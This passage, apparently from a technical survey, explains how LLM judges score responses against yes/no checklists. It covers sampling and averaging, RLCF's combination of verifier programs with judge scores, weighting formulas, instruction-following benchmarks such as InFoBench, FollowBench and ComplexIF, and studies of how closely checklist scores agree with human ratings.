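A language model usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same judge can give different answers to the same question. Wei and colleagues had Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, answer each checklist question three times. Its answers were inconsistent on more than half of the questions, compared with the 75% expected from choosing yes or no at random with equal odds.

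One remedy is to take a vote. Dash and colleagues sample $J$ answers to item $k$, compute the share $\hat p_k$ that are "yes", and pass the item if $\hat p_k$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. When the model grades its own responses, they set $\tau$ to 0.75, so an item needs three yes votes out of three or six out of eight. If each vote has an 80% chance of being yes, the item passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% with eight. Going from three votes to eight raised the trained model's IFEval score from 76.27 to 77.02. The small gain may come from less noise or from no longer requiring a unanimous vote. With a separate, stronger judge, they use only one answer per item.

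For each item, RLCF samples 25 numerical scores from the judge and averages them. It uses a temperature of 1.3, which makes the judge's output more varied than usual. If the samples are independent, averaging $n$ of them divides the random spread by $\sqrt n$, so 25 samples reduce it by a factor of 5 and three samples by a factor of 1.7. The average also preserves the difference between scores such as 55 and 95, which a vote with a threshold of 50 would count equally as passes.

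This grading is the slowest part of the method. On eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, it took 32 hours with three samples per item, 40 with five, 72 with ten and 92 with 25. Training each model afterwards took about three hours. Taking 25 samples instead of three less than tripled the grading time, probably because the judge processes the long prompt once for all the samples and each output is only a number.

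*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that using fewer than 25 samples made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench. The losses there were significant for "content" constraints, which narrow what an open-ended answer should cover, and for "situation" constraints. The paper suggests that steadier scores help with difficult, ambiguous requirements. Five samples therefore seem sensible for lists made up mostly of format rules, where they cut grading time by more than half.

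Sampling can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. If it wrongly counts "traveller" as breaking the ban on "travel", most of 25 samples will repeat the error. Adding different judges may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of several judges' grades, and it was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

### Checking programs in RLCF

In RLCF, a language model also writes a checking program for an item when code can test it exactly. The prompt limits programs to syntax and format, forbids approximations, and allows code only if the model is 100% sure. It also includes a claim that a "reliable and cheap" human expert will handle everything else, and recommends deferring to this expert 95% of the time. There is no human expert, and the judge grades those items.

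The prompt includes examples of which items to check with a program. A program is used to check whether a text contains any Arabic, because Arabic characters have known numerical codes. It isn't used to check whether a history course includes two mid-term exams and a final, because a response could describe the exams in many ways.

The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and RLCF averages it with the judge's score. If $m_k$ is the mean of the judge's 25 scores and $c_k$ is the program's result, the item score is

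$$s_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{m_k+c_k}{2} & \text{if the item has a program,}\\[2mm] m_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the "travel" item, the program finds the word and returns 0. If the judge also detects the word, its scores might average 10, which gives an item score of 5. If the judge misses the word and its scores average 90, the item score is 45. Averaging in the program's 0 only halves the judge's error, which seems odd when the program's answer is exact.

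Averaging does help when the program is wrong. In the Spanish translation example from the first section, the judge distinguished the correct translation from the string of fragments, but the program gave both 100. Despite the warnings, the model had written inexact code, which may have looked only for certain characters or words.

The evidence for adding programs to the judge in this way is mixed. The RLCF researchers tested each component separately and together by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose strict success rate on FollowBench rose from 71.4 to 73.6 with programs alone, 73.8 with the judge alone and 75.3 with both. But on format constraints, where programs should help most, adding them to the judge lowered the score from 68.7 to 64.0. Adding them also lowered the strict success rate from 55.3 to 51.7 when training began from the base version of the model, which had no earlier instruction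 training.

### Three formulas and one response

The simplest scores use only each item's yes/no answer $y_k$ and, for the importance-weighted score, its weight $w_k$. Suppose the generator gives the bullet-count and Paris items weights of 100 each and the "travel" item a weight of 50.

| Rule | Formula | Paris response |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k y_k$ | $(1+1+0)/3=0.67$ |
| Importance-weighted score | $\frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{\sum_k w_k}$ | $(100+100+0)/250=0.80$ |
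| Strict success | $\prod_k y_k$ | $1\times1\times0=0$ |

The pass rate depends only on how many items a response satisfies, so fixing any failed item raises it by the same amount. The weighted score also depends on how much importance the generator assigns to each item. Swapping the weights of the first and third items would lower the same response's score from 0.80 to 0.60.

RLCF uses the weighted formula with its item scores $s_k$ in place of $y_k$. Leaving aside the universal item, if the first two items score 99 and 95 and the "travel" item scores 5, the total is 78.6 out of 100. If the judge misses the word and that item scores 45 instead, the total rises to 86.6.

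Strict success, which rewards a response only if it satisfies every item, is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. When Dash and colleagues checked their 20-billion-parameter judge against exact programs, it accepted 87.3% of the items that responses satisfied. If its mistakes are independent, a response that satisfies all eight items on a list would achieve strict success only $0.873^8$, or about 34%, of the time. Its pass rate, the share of items the judge accepts, would average 0.87.

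As a compromise, Dash and colleagues give a reward of 1 in their self-grading method to a response that satisfies every item. Any other response gets its pass rate multiplied by a constant $\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the Paris response would get 0.33, and removing "travel" would raise its reward to 1. A later section covers the theory of when partial credit helps training.

### Confidence and tree-based weights

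A *confidence-based score* replaces each yes/no answer with the judge's probability of saying yes. Wei and colleagues calculate it as

$$\hat y_k=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

and average the results over the list. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.15 and "no" 0.60 on the "travel" item, with the rest going to other words, the item scores 0.20. With 0.98 and 0.95 on the other two items, the Paris response scores 0.71. For a judge that answers immediately, one call gives roughly what the average of many sampled votes would give.

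This rule rewards responses that the judge is sure about, so it depends on how reliable the judge's confidence is. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models on grading students' answers and found that 86% of their confidence values were above 0.8 and 0.62% were below 0.2. With a judge like that, the score will usually be close to the plain yes/no answer, and a confident mistake will count almost in full.

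TOWER changes the weights instead. GPT-4-Turbo arranges the items in a tree, with the most basic requirements at the top and the requirements that modify them below. For example, "Is the generated text a letter?" goes above "Is the generated letter warm and supportive?" An item at level $\ell$ gets a weight of $1/\ell$. On the Paris list, the item about the subject would probably be at level 1 and the other two at level 2, so their weights would be 1, ½ and ½, and the response would score 0.75.

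Ziems and colleagues had four students rank the importance of items from InFoBench. The tree's order had an average correlation of 0.72 with the students' rankings, nearly as high as the 0.74 among the students themselves. The correlation was only 0.28 when GPT-4-Turbo rated importance from 1 to 5 instead, and 0.13 when it ranked the items directly. The gap between the model's direct ranking and its tree is strange, and the prompts may be partly responsible. Still, the low correlation for ratings is a reason to be cautious about RLCF's weights, which also come from asking a model how important each item is.

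Changing the weights can change which model looks better. When every item counts equally, as in InFoBench's dataset-level ratio (DRFR), Llama-3-70B scores 82.7 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 79.6. Under TOWER, which weights items unequally, they score 79.3 and 81.9. Ziems and colleagues asked people to choose between the responses on which the two measures disagreed most, and their choices matched TOWER's 68% of the time.

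But the tree represents how requirements relate to each other, not how much the user cares about them. A ban on a word will usually sit low in the tree, even if it is the user's main concern. A failure at the top also doesn't cancel the items below it, so a poem can earn points for being warm and supportive when the user asked for a letter. Some image-checking methods prevent this by making some questions depend on the answers to others.

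### Redundant items, trivial items and decisive failures

Suppose the generator adds a duplicate item, "Are all three bullets free of the word 'travel'?", to the Paris list. The response now fails two items out of four, and its pass rate falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Weights don't solve this unless the generator divides the importance between the two items. Strict success stays the same if the judge is perfect, but real judges make mistakes, and each duplicate is another chance to wrongly fail a good response. The merging tool in Zhou and Tan's library finds duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meanings, and a language model then combines them.

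Trivial items inflate scores. For example, adding "Is the response in English?" raises the Paris response's score from 2/3 to 3/4. This does less harm in GRPO training than on a benchmark, because an item that every response passes leaves the advantages unchanged.

Wei and colleagues reduce the weight of easy items by learning the weights from responses that people or stronger models have scored. In one example, a seven-item checklist for an engineering problem about a pressurised cylinder, equal weights would be about 0.14 each. The learned weight was 0.296 for calculating the radial stress and only 0.069 for halving the diameter to get the radius, a step that responses seldom get wrong. The method requires scored responses to the same question, which a developer with 130,000 new instructions won't have.

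An average can also hide a decisive failure. A recipe for someone with a peanut allergy could satisfy nine out of ten items but fail the tenth because it includes peanut butter. Its pass rate would be 0.9, and giving the allergy item twice the weight of the others would only lower the score to 0.82. Strict success would give the recipe zero, but it would also give zero to a safe recipe that left out the cooking time.

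*InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, has "autofail" conditions for this purpose. A response that meets any of them fails, whatever its numerical score. A checklist could do the same by marking a few items as essential, giving zero to a response that fails any of them and scoring other responses by their pass rate. Somebody then has to decide which items are essential. The allergy item obviously is, but the ban on the word "travel" is harder to judge because the user didn't explain it.

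## Benchmarks that score responses requirement by requirement

A benchmark has to combine answers twice, first across the items on one checklist and then across hundreds of instructions. InFoBench, the 2024 test from Qin and colleagues, does this in a way that most later benchmarks follow or adjust.

### InFoBench

InFoBench consists of an Easy Set of 252 instructions from an earlier collection and a Hard Set of 248 that the researchers created. Easy instructions average 18 words and 2.7 questions each, while Hard ones average 59 words and 6.3 questions. An expert wrote the questions, and a second expert had to agree that the instruction sounded natural and that the questions were clear and atomic.

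One Easy instruction reads "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews." It has three questions: whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is designed for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. Qin and colleagues admit that the third is weak, because people disagree about what counts as helpful.

A Hard instruction on the same subject asks for ten one-sentence reviews and a summary. It has eight questions:

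1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Is there a summary after the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

These questions are much easier to answer, but they aren't independent. A response that stops after ten perfect reviews fails the last three questions, so omitting the summary is penalized three times as heavily as making every review positive. ComplexBench, a benchmark Wen (2024) presented later the same year, accounts for such dependencies in its final score.

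Each InFoBench question also has up to three labels for the type of constraint it tests:

- **Content:** the topics or details to cover.
- **Linguistic:** grammar, vocabulary or dialect, such as Victorian English.
- **Style:** the tone and the intended audience.
- **Format:** the structure, such as a sonnet or a bulleted list.
- **Number:** lengths and counts.

About two-thirds of the constraints in the Easy Set concern content, while the Hard Set has a more even mix.

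### The decomposed requirements following ratio

InFoBench's score is the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR), which pools the questions from all the instructions. If $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when the response to instruction $i$ satisfies question $j$ and 0 otherwise, and instruction $i$ has $m_i$ questions, then

$$\text{DRFR}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The obvious alternative is to calculate a pass rate for each instruction and average the pass rates. The two can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two models respond to both hotel instructions:

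| | Questionnaire | Ten reviews | Average pass rate | DRFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 4 of 8 | 0.75 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Model B | 1 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 0.67 | 9/11 = 0.82 |

Model A has the higher average because the two instructions count equally, but Model B has the higher DRFR because the longer instruction has eight of the eleven questions.

InFoBench gives more weight to instructions with more questions, which affects its rankings. The Hard Set contains about half of the instructions but 69% of the questions. Claude 2.1 scored 82.9% on the Easy Set and 87.9% on the Hard Set, which gave it 86.4% overall and third place among six models. If the two sets counted equally, it would score 85.4% and come fifth. Giving more weight to longer instructions is reasonable if they are the ones that separate good models from bad ones. But the number of questions also depends on how finely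 an expert splits an instruction, so splitting one too finely raises its weight in the benchmark.

### Agreement between graders

Qin and colleagues tested whether the questions make people's judgments more consistent. Three experts in language processing graded responses from five models to 50 instructions, half from each set. They first gave every response a score from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions. For each pair of responses to an instruction, the researchers recorded whether each expert had graded the first higher, the second higher or both the same. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

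Kappa was 0.284 with the 1 to 5 scores and 0.532 with the questions. It rose more on the Easy Set (from 0.241 to 0.537) than on the Hard Set (from 0.302 to 0.493), although the paper's introduction says the advantage was greatest on the Hard Set. The order of grading may have raised agreement on the questions a little, since the experts had already read every response once by then. The gap is still large, but 0.532 indicates only moderate agreement.

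The researchers then looked for a cheaper source of answers. They treated the experts' majority vote as correct and compared it with the majority vote of three crowd workers and with GPT-4's answers:

| Grader | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% (by definition) | \$1,416 | 24 hours |
| Crowd workers | 84% | \$187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 89% | \$19.40 | 1 hour |

GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd workers at about a tenth of the cost, so Qin and colleagues used it to grade the full benchmark. It was much less reliable at comparing two responses. GPT-4's answers ranked the two responses as the experts' answers did (first better, second better or tied) for only 59% of pairs. It reversed the experts' order for just 3% of pairs, compared with 13.7% for the crowd workers, so nearly all of its errors confused a tie with a win. These errors can largely average out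 over 500 instructions, but they matter more when a single comparison decides which response a model trains on.

People graded only 10% of the instructions, so all of this evidence comes from 50 instructions and five models from 2023. The questions also cover only what an instruction explicitly requests. A critique of van Gogh's *Starry Night* that gives the wrong date for the painting could pass every question, because InFoBench doesn't assess truthfulness or harm.

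Of the six models in the full evaluation, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored highest, at 89.4%, and Vicuna-13B scored lowest, at 78.4%. All six did worst on number and linguistic constraints.

### FollowBench's five levels

FollowBench can isolate the effect of adding a requirement because Jiang and colleagues start with a simple request and add one constraint at a time, up to level 5. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1 and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The 820 instructions form 164 such sequences. InFoBench can't isolate this effect because its long instructions differ from its short ones in subject as well as length.

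Most chains add constraints of one type: content, situation (background about the user or setting), style or format. Some mix several types. In the "example" category, the prompt instead contains sample questions and answers, and each level above the first adds a sample in the wrong template, which the model has to ignore.

Programs grade the instructions with definite answers, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half of the benchmark. GPT-4 sees the whole chain of instructions instead of only the last one, so it can tell which constraint each level added. In a check on 100 responses, its decisions agreed with the majority judgment of three people 88% of the time. Without the chain, agreement fell to 79%. It was 67% when GPT-4 scored overall quality from 0 to 10 and the researchers counted anything above 5 as a pass.

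FollowBench calculates two of its three measures separately for each level. The soft satisfaction rate is the average share of constraints that a response meets, and the hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint. Pooling a level's constraints, as DRFR does with requirements, would give the same soft rate, because every instruction at that level has the same number of constraints.

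The third measure, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is the average number of levels a model completes in a chain before its first failure. If a model fully satisfies levels 1, 2 and 4 of the film chain but fails levels 3 and 5, its CSL for that chain is 2, because level 4 comes after the first failure.

GPT-4 was the best of 13 models in 2023:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
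|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard satisfaction rate (%) | 84.7 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| Soft satisfaction rate (%) | 84.7 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 72.3 |

CSL measures how far a model gets through a chain of instructions before its first mistake, which isn't the same as the most constraints it can handle. GPT-4's CSL was 3.3, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that even the best models could follow only about three added constraints. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-4 satisfied all five constraints on 61.9% of the level 5 instructions and did better at level 4 than at level 3. After failing one level of a chain, it failed all the later ones only 42.2% of the time.

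The table also shows that GPT-4's failures tend to occur together in the same responses. If it satisfied each level 5 constraint independently 72.3% of the time, it would satisfy all five in about 20% of responses. The actual figure was three times as high, so most responses either satisfied every constraint or failed several. The example category probably accounts for some of this, since its extra "constraints" are distractions from a single pattern.

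### Other languages and longer conversations

Both benchmarks needed people to write or check the requirements and graded one reply to one message. Later benchmarks changed these features. *CFBench*, which has 1,000 Chinese examples, also ranks requirements by priority.

For XIFBench, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o add one to five constraints to each of 93 basic instructions and then extract the yes/no questions for the checklist. They translated the instructions from English into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, but left the questions in English. The judge reads, for example, a Swahili response alongside the original English instruction and questions, so it scores every language against the same checklist. The translations altered the meaning of only 0.29% of the requirements. Li and colleagues had to leave out constraints that don't carry over between languages, such as capital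 letters and alliteration.

XIFBench reports DRFR and strict success under other names, and the difference between them is greatest in languages with less training data. Llama-3.1-70B satisfied 80.9% of the requirements in Hindi but achieved strict success on only 42.7% of instructions. Qwen-2.5-72B's strict success fell from 67.7% in English to 10.4% in Swahili. GPT-4o's strict success fell only from 76.9% to 65.6%. GPT-4o was also the judge, so the judge could probably read Swahili, although it may have scored its own responses too highly.

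*StructFlowBench*, from a different group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), extended the format to 155 dialogues with 643 turns in total. Each turn has a checklist covering the user's new request, and most also have questions about how the reply should relate to earlier turns. A user might follow up on the last answer, revise the last request, return to something from several turns ago, open up a subtopic or ask for a summary. Every model receives the same prewritten history, so an early mistake by the model under test can't affect later turns.

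The best model on StructFlowBench, DeepSeek-v3, passed 99% of the questions about follow-ups but only 80% of those about revised requests, and every other model also did worst on revisions. This weakness matters because people usually revise a request when they didn't like the first answer. The benchmark reports both DRFR and the average pass rate, which never differ by more than a percentage point. The choice between them matters much less when checklists are short and similar in length.

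DeepSeek-v3's overall DRFR was 98%, which leaves little room to measure improvement. To leave more room, newer benchmarks use longer lists, less obvious requirements and scores based on strict success.

### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

The scores below aren't directly comparable with each other, because the tasks, judges and dates all differ:

| Benchmark | What the model must satisfy | Leading model | Strict success |
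|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | Five added constraints | GPT-4 (2023) | 61.9% |
| XIFBench | One instruction, averaged over six languages | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 74.7% |
| StructFlowBench | One turn of a dialogue | DeepSeek-v3 (2025) | 93% |
| AdvancedIF | Complex requests, conversations and system prompts | GPT-5 (November 2025) | 77.9% |
| ComplexConstraints | A professional request with 10 to 40 criteria | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (late 2026) | 73.7% |
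| ComplexIF, program-checked part | One to three constraints from a conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 48.4% |

In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), human experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their checklists, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Some prompts are single requests, some depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, and others test whether the model follows a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the conversation starts. GPT-5 achieved strict success on 86.9% of the single requests, 73.9% of the conversations and 72.8% of the system prompts. Longer checklists could explain the lower score on system prompts, which average 9.8 criteria compared with 7.4 for single requests, but not the lower score on conversations, which average 6.1.

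ComplexConstraints, the 75-prompt benchmark from Mehta and colleagues, goes beyond the explicit requests to which InFoBench is restricted. Its 1,559 criteria include things a competent professional would know without being told. Surge AI, the company behind it, gives the example of a restaurant rota. If some employees' religion forbids pork, the manager shouldn't have to add that they can't be assigned to prepare it. Other constraints apply only under certain conditions. For example, an automatic refund depends on the customer's balance and fraud score.

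On 3 June 2026, the best model passed every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen was at 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 70.8% on the leaderboard page that also carries Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests. The prompts and criteria are public, so models may have trained on some of them, but a rise this large probably reflects real improvement too.

Strict success makes the improvement look large because a response must meet every criterion, and a prompt has about 21 on average. If failures were independent, the strict success rate would rise from 40.4% to 73.7% when the share of criteria satisfied rose only from about 95.7% to 98.5%. A pooled score like DRFR would therefore rise by less than three points.

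In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their harder test partly from older ones. They took requests from InFoBench, StructFlowBench and a third benchmark, removed the original requirements, and had language models turn the requests into conversations of four to ten user turns. They then added one to three constraints from IFBench at different points in each conversation. The final response must satisfy all of these constraints, which programs check. To make sure every task was possible, they kept only those that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts.

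On ComplexIF, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 48.4%, and the average across 14 models was 25.1%. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was only about a third of their pass rate with one. Lengthening the conversation from four turns to ten had no detectable effect, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. This suggests that models have trouble satisfying several constraints together, not remembering them. These results don't contradict AdvancedIF's lower scores on conversations, since ComplexIF never compares a conversation with a single message.

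The 48.4% figure probably understates what current models can do, because the study didn't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6. Gemini 3.1 Pro also led ComplexConstraints in June, with 40.4%. On IFBench itself, where most tasks are a single message, Grok 4.3 came first with 83.3% in a 2026 ranking on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page.

In *LIFT* (2026), which applies constraints to particular sections of a document, the four leading models scored close to the maximum on document structure, emoji counts and content. Their scores varied most on lists, tables, code snippets and capitalization. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and the other three scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

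Another part of ComplexIF has 10,003 checklist items on things like tone and audience, most of which need a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on this part, but it had also written the tasks, supplied the solutions used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of the three judges. Xu and colleagues found that replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by five to nine points but hardly changed the ranking of models. That change is larger than the three-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on AdvancedIF, so a small difference between two published scores means little unless the same judge graded both.

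## How well checklist scores match human judgments

Judges' scores can differ by several points even when they grade the same checklist items, as on ComplexIF. Supporters of checklists argue that judges disagree even more without them, because a score from 1 to 5 leaves more room for interpretation than a narrow yes/no question. By this argument, a checklist should bring judges' answers closer to each other and to people's.

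This argument makes three predictions, and each needs its own measure:

- Different judges should agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures this on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.
- Checklist scores should rise and fall with human ratings. Two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, are 1 when judges and people put the responses in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.
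- Given two responses, a judge should pick the one people prefer.

Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that their scores match human judgments. Five judges that graded only by word count, for example, would agree perfectly and often be wrong. InFoBench's human experts agreed more with one another when they answered yes/no questions, but this doesn't show that a model's answers match theirs.

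### CheckEval and its shared lists

The main early evidence for checklists comes from *CheckEval* (2024), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, who are a different group from the one behind RefineBench. They wrote a checklist for each quality that people had rated in older datasets, such as the fluency of a news summary. First, people divided the quality into narrower parts, such as grammar and readability, and wrote a question for each. GPT-4o then added questions from other angles and more detailed versions of the existing ones. For example, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" led to a question about the spelling of names. Finally, GPT-4o removed questions that overlapped or didn't fit the quality, leaving roughly 25 per quality on the summary dataset. A text's score is the share of questions answered "yes".

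CheckEval uses the same fluency questions for every summary, so people only have to check the list once and can do it carefully. Its results therefore concern general writing quality rather than whether a text does what a particular user asked for, and they support instruction-specific checklists only indirectly.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judges: three GPT models and nine open models with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. They compared CheckEval with G-Eval, an earlier method that asks the judge for one rating per quality. These are some of the Spearman correlations with expert ratings on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries:

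| Judge | G-Eval (one rating) | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Most of the average improvement comes from judges that did badly with a single rating. The two judges that did best with G-Eval gained only 0.03 and 0.01.

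Splitting a rating into parts can also make it match human judgments less closely. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall essay ratings with separate ratings for five qualities, such as organization and word choice. On one essay question, GPT-4o's overall ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.44 with people's. Its separate ratings had correlations between 0.36 and 0.50, higher than the overall ratings on four of the five qualities. Llama-3.1-70B's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.58, and its separate ratings had lower correlations on all five. Adding examples and context to the separate ratings raised GPT-4o's correlations to between 0.47 and 0.55, so how well the instructions explain each quality may matter as much as the splitting.

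CheckEval's improvement in agreement among judges is much larger. Across all 12 judges, alpha rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 on the summaries, and from 0.06 to 0.45 on a dataset of conversations. On the conversations, the gain is smaller when measured by Fleiss' kappa, which rose from 0.34 to 0.45.

Without a checklist, newer judges also agree with each other much more than older ones do. In October 2026, Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* gave G-Eval's original prompts to five recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Their alpha on SummEval was 0.54, higher than CheckEval achieved with its 12 older judges. The two studies may calculate alpha differently, but the result is still a reason to doubt that current judges need a checklist to agree with each other.

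Lee and colleagues also had three people apply the checklist to 20 summaries. These people's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the dataset's original human ratings. Checklist scores from three large judge models correlated slightly better with the people's checklist scores, at 0.72 or 0.73. Some of the gap between checklist scores and human ratings seems to come from the checklist itself, since it remains when people do the grading, though 20 summaries is a small sample.

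### When judges agree with each other but not with people

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judges rank 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, the pair that disagreed most put only 7 models in the same position. When they answered yes/no items instead, this rose to 14. The judges could also read a checklist when giving a single score, so the improvement probably comes from recording a separate answer to each item and calculating the score from those answers.

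Agreement reached 16 out of 16 after the researchers filtered the items, but that figure is less convincing because the filters removed 35% of the items, partly based on how these three judges had graded these 16 models. For instance, they dropped an item if the two best models failed it and the worst one passed. The study also didn't compare its results with human ratings. GPT-5.2 ranked first, and it had written the items and one of the three reference responses behind them. If that biased the items, all three judges would reproduce the bias by applying them faithfully.

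Even with separate checklist items, judges agree less on the answer to each item than on rankings. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer on 78.5% of criteria for research reports, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for reports by the weakest of the three systems that wrote them and 0.40 for reports by the best. This difference matters because benchmarks and training runs usually need to distinguish between good responses.

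Han and Kim tested whether judges that agree more with each other also agree more with people. They split each quality's scoring guidelines into smaller criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the ones that their five judges disagreed about most. The judges still gave one overall score, so the study tested clearer criteria rather than item-by-item grading. On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but the Kendall correlation with expert ratings stayed at about 0.50. When Opus rewrote randomly chosen criteria instead, agreement among the judges hardly changed, and the correlation with experts was slightly higher, at 0.52.

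This is probably because rewriting an ambiguous criterion fixes one reading of it, which may not be the one people had in mind. On the Paris list, a rewrite could specify whether "travelling" breaks the ban on "travel". Every judge would then give the same answer, but the user might disagree with it. Han and Kim recommend using judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria and a few human labels to decide what the criteria should mean.

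*PReMISE* (2026), from Amazon, reports that sets of criteria with high agreement among judges can still be easy to exploit. Keeping only the criteria that best predicted human preferences raised a judge's accuracy on pairs of responses from 65.0% to 68.6%.

### Using checklists selectively

Furuhashi and colleagues compared six ways of generating checklists and also asked whether a judge needs a checklist at all. Their eight judges ranged from models with seven billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each judge first graded a response or a pair of responses ten times without a checklist, explaining its reasoning before each decision. It then used a checklist only if the inconsistency among its ten answers reached a chosen threshold. For example, if seven votes favoured the first response in a pair and three favoured the second, the inconsistency was three.

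When judges chose between two responses, using checklists selectively often beat both never using them and always using them. The improvement was statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and generation method. These were all six methods for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, five for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Qwen2.5-32B. The other four judges had no significant gains. Grading without a checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges.

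When judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. Half of the judges matched human scores least closely with the baseline generated checklist, and did better with no checklist.

Part of the difference may come from the human judgments. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, which come from the LLMBar dataset. The single responses come from InFoBench, where the correlation between experts' scores was only 0.35 on easy instructions and 0.52 on hard ones. Such low agreement limits how closely any judge can match the experts' scores. The study also had far fewer single responses than pairs, so a small gain would have been harder to detect.

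The study doesn't test pass rates, because the judge chose the final grade itself after answering the items and could ignore its answers. This could be why smaller judges gained so little on the pairs. In CheckEval, by contrast, the score is calculated from the answers, and some of the weakest judges gained the most.

To find the items responsible, Furuhashi and colleagues took the checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's grades furthest from people's and removed one item at a time. For about 40% of the items, doing so brought the grades closer to people's, though usually only slightly. The researchers read 204 of the most harmful items and found 87% of them reasonable. Of the reasonable items, 77% matched something on a checklist that people had written.

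The researchers conclude that the mismatch comes partly from the human ratings, because people's overall scores don't consistently follow the criteria people write down. InFoBench's low correlations make this plausible. But the analysis used only one judge, among the smallest in the study, and even a valid checklist item makes the score less accurate when the judge answers it wrongly.

About 57% of the helpful items covered something stated in the instruction, and another 28% covered something important that it left implicit. A checklist that only repeats the instruction would miss the second group.

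### Picking the response people prefer

Zhou and Tan's test, in which GPT-5 graded 100 RewardBench pairs, measures preference accuracy. These are the full results, including ties:

| Checklist method | Preferred response scored higher | Rejected response scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| Candidate-based | 70 | 16 | 14 |

If ties count as half correct, as in Furuhashi and colleagues' study, accuracy is 82.5% for direct lists and 77% for candidate-based ones. Both are far better than guessing, which supports Zhou and Tan's conclusion that the scores align with human preferences. But Zhou and Tan didn't ask GPT-5 to choose without a checklist, so we can't tell from their test whether the checklists improved its choices.

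Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, did include that comparison, although with older judges. They used about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses in which real users had picked a winner. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same response:

| What the judge used | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
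| No checklist | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| List written from the prompt alone | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| List written from the prompt and sample responses | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Refined list | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Both simple kinds of list made the judges less accurate, and lists written from the prompt alone lowered their accuracy by at least ten points. Ties may explain part of this drop, since two responses can easily satisfy the same number of items. This happened in about 15 of Zhou and Tan's 100 pairs.

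The refined lists start from the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the samples satisfy an item, the generator splits it into narrower items that separate the samples better. It drops items that overlap with others or favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. A final step gives less weight to items whose answers tend to be correlated. With equal weights, GPT-4o still reached 71.2%, so most of the improvement over using no checklist came from better items.

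These results support looking at sample responses while writing a checklist, as candidate-based generation does. They also suggest that the generator then needs to remove misleading items.

### Passing or failing a single response

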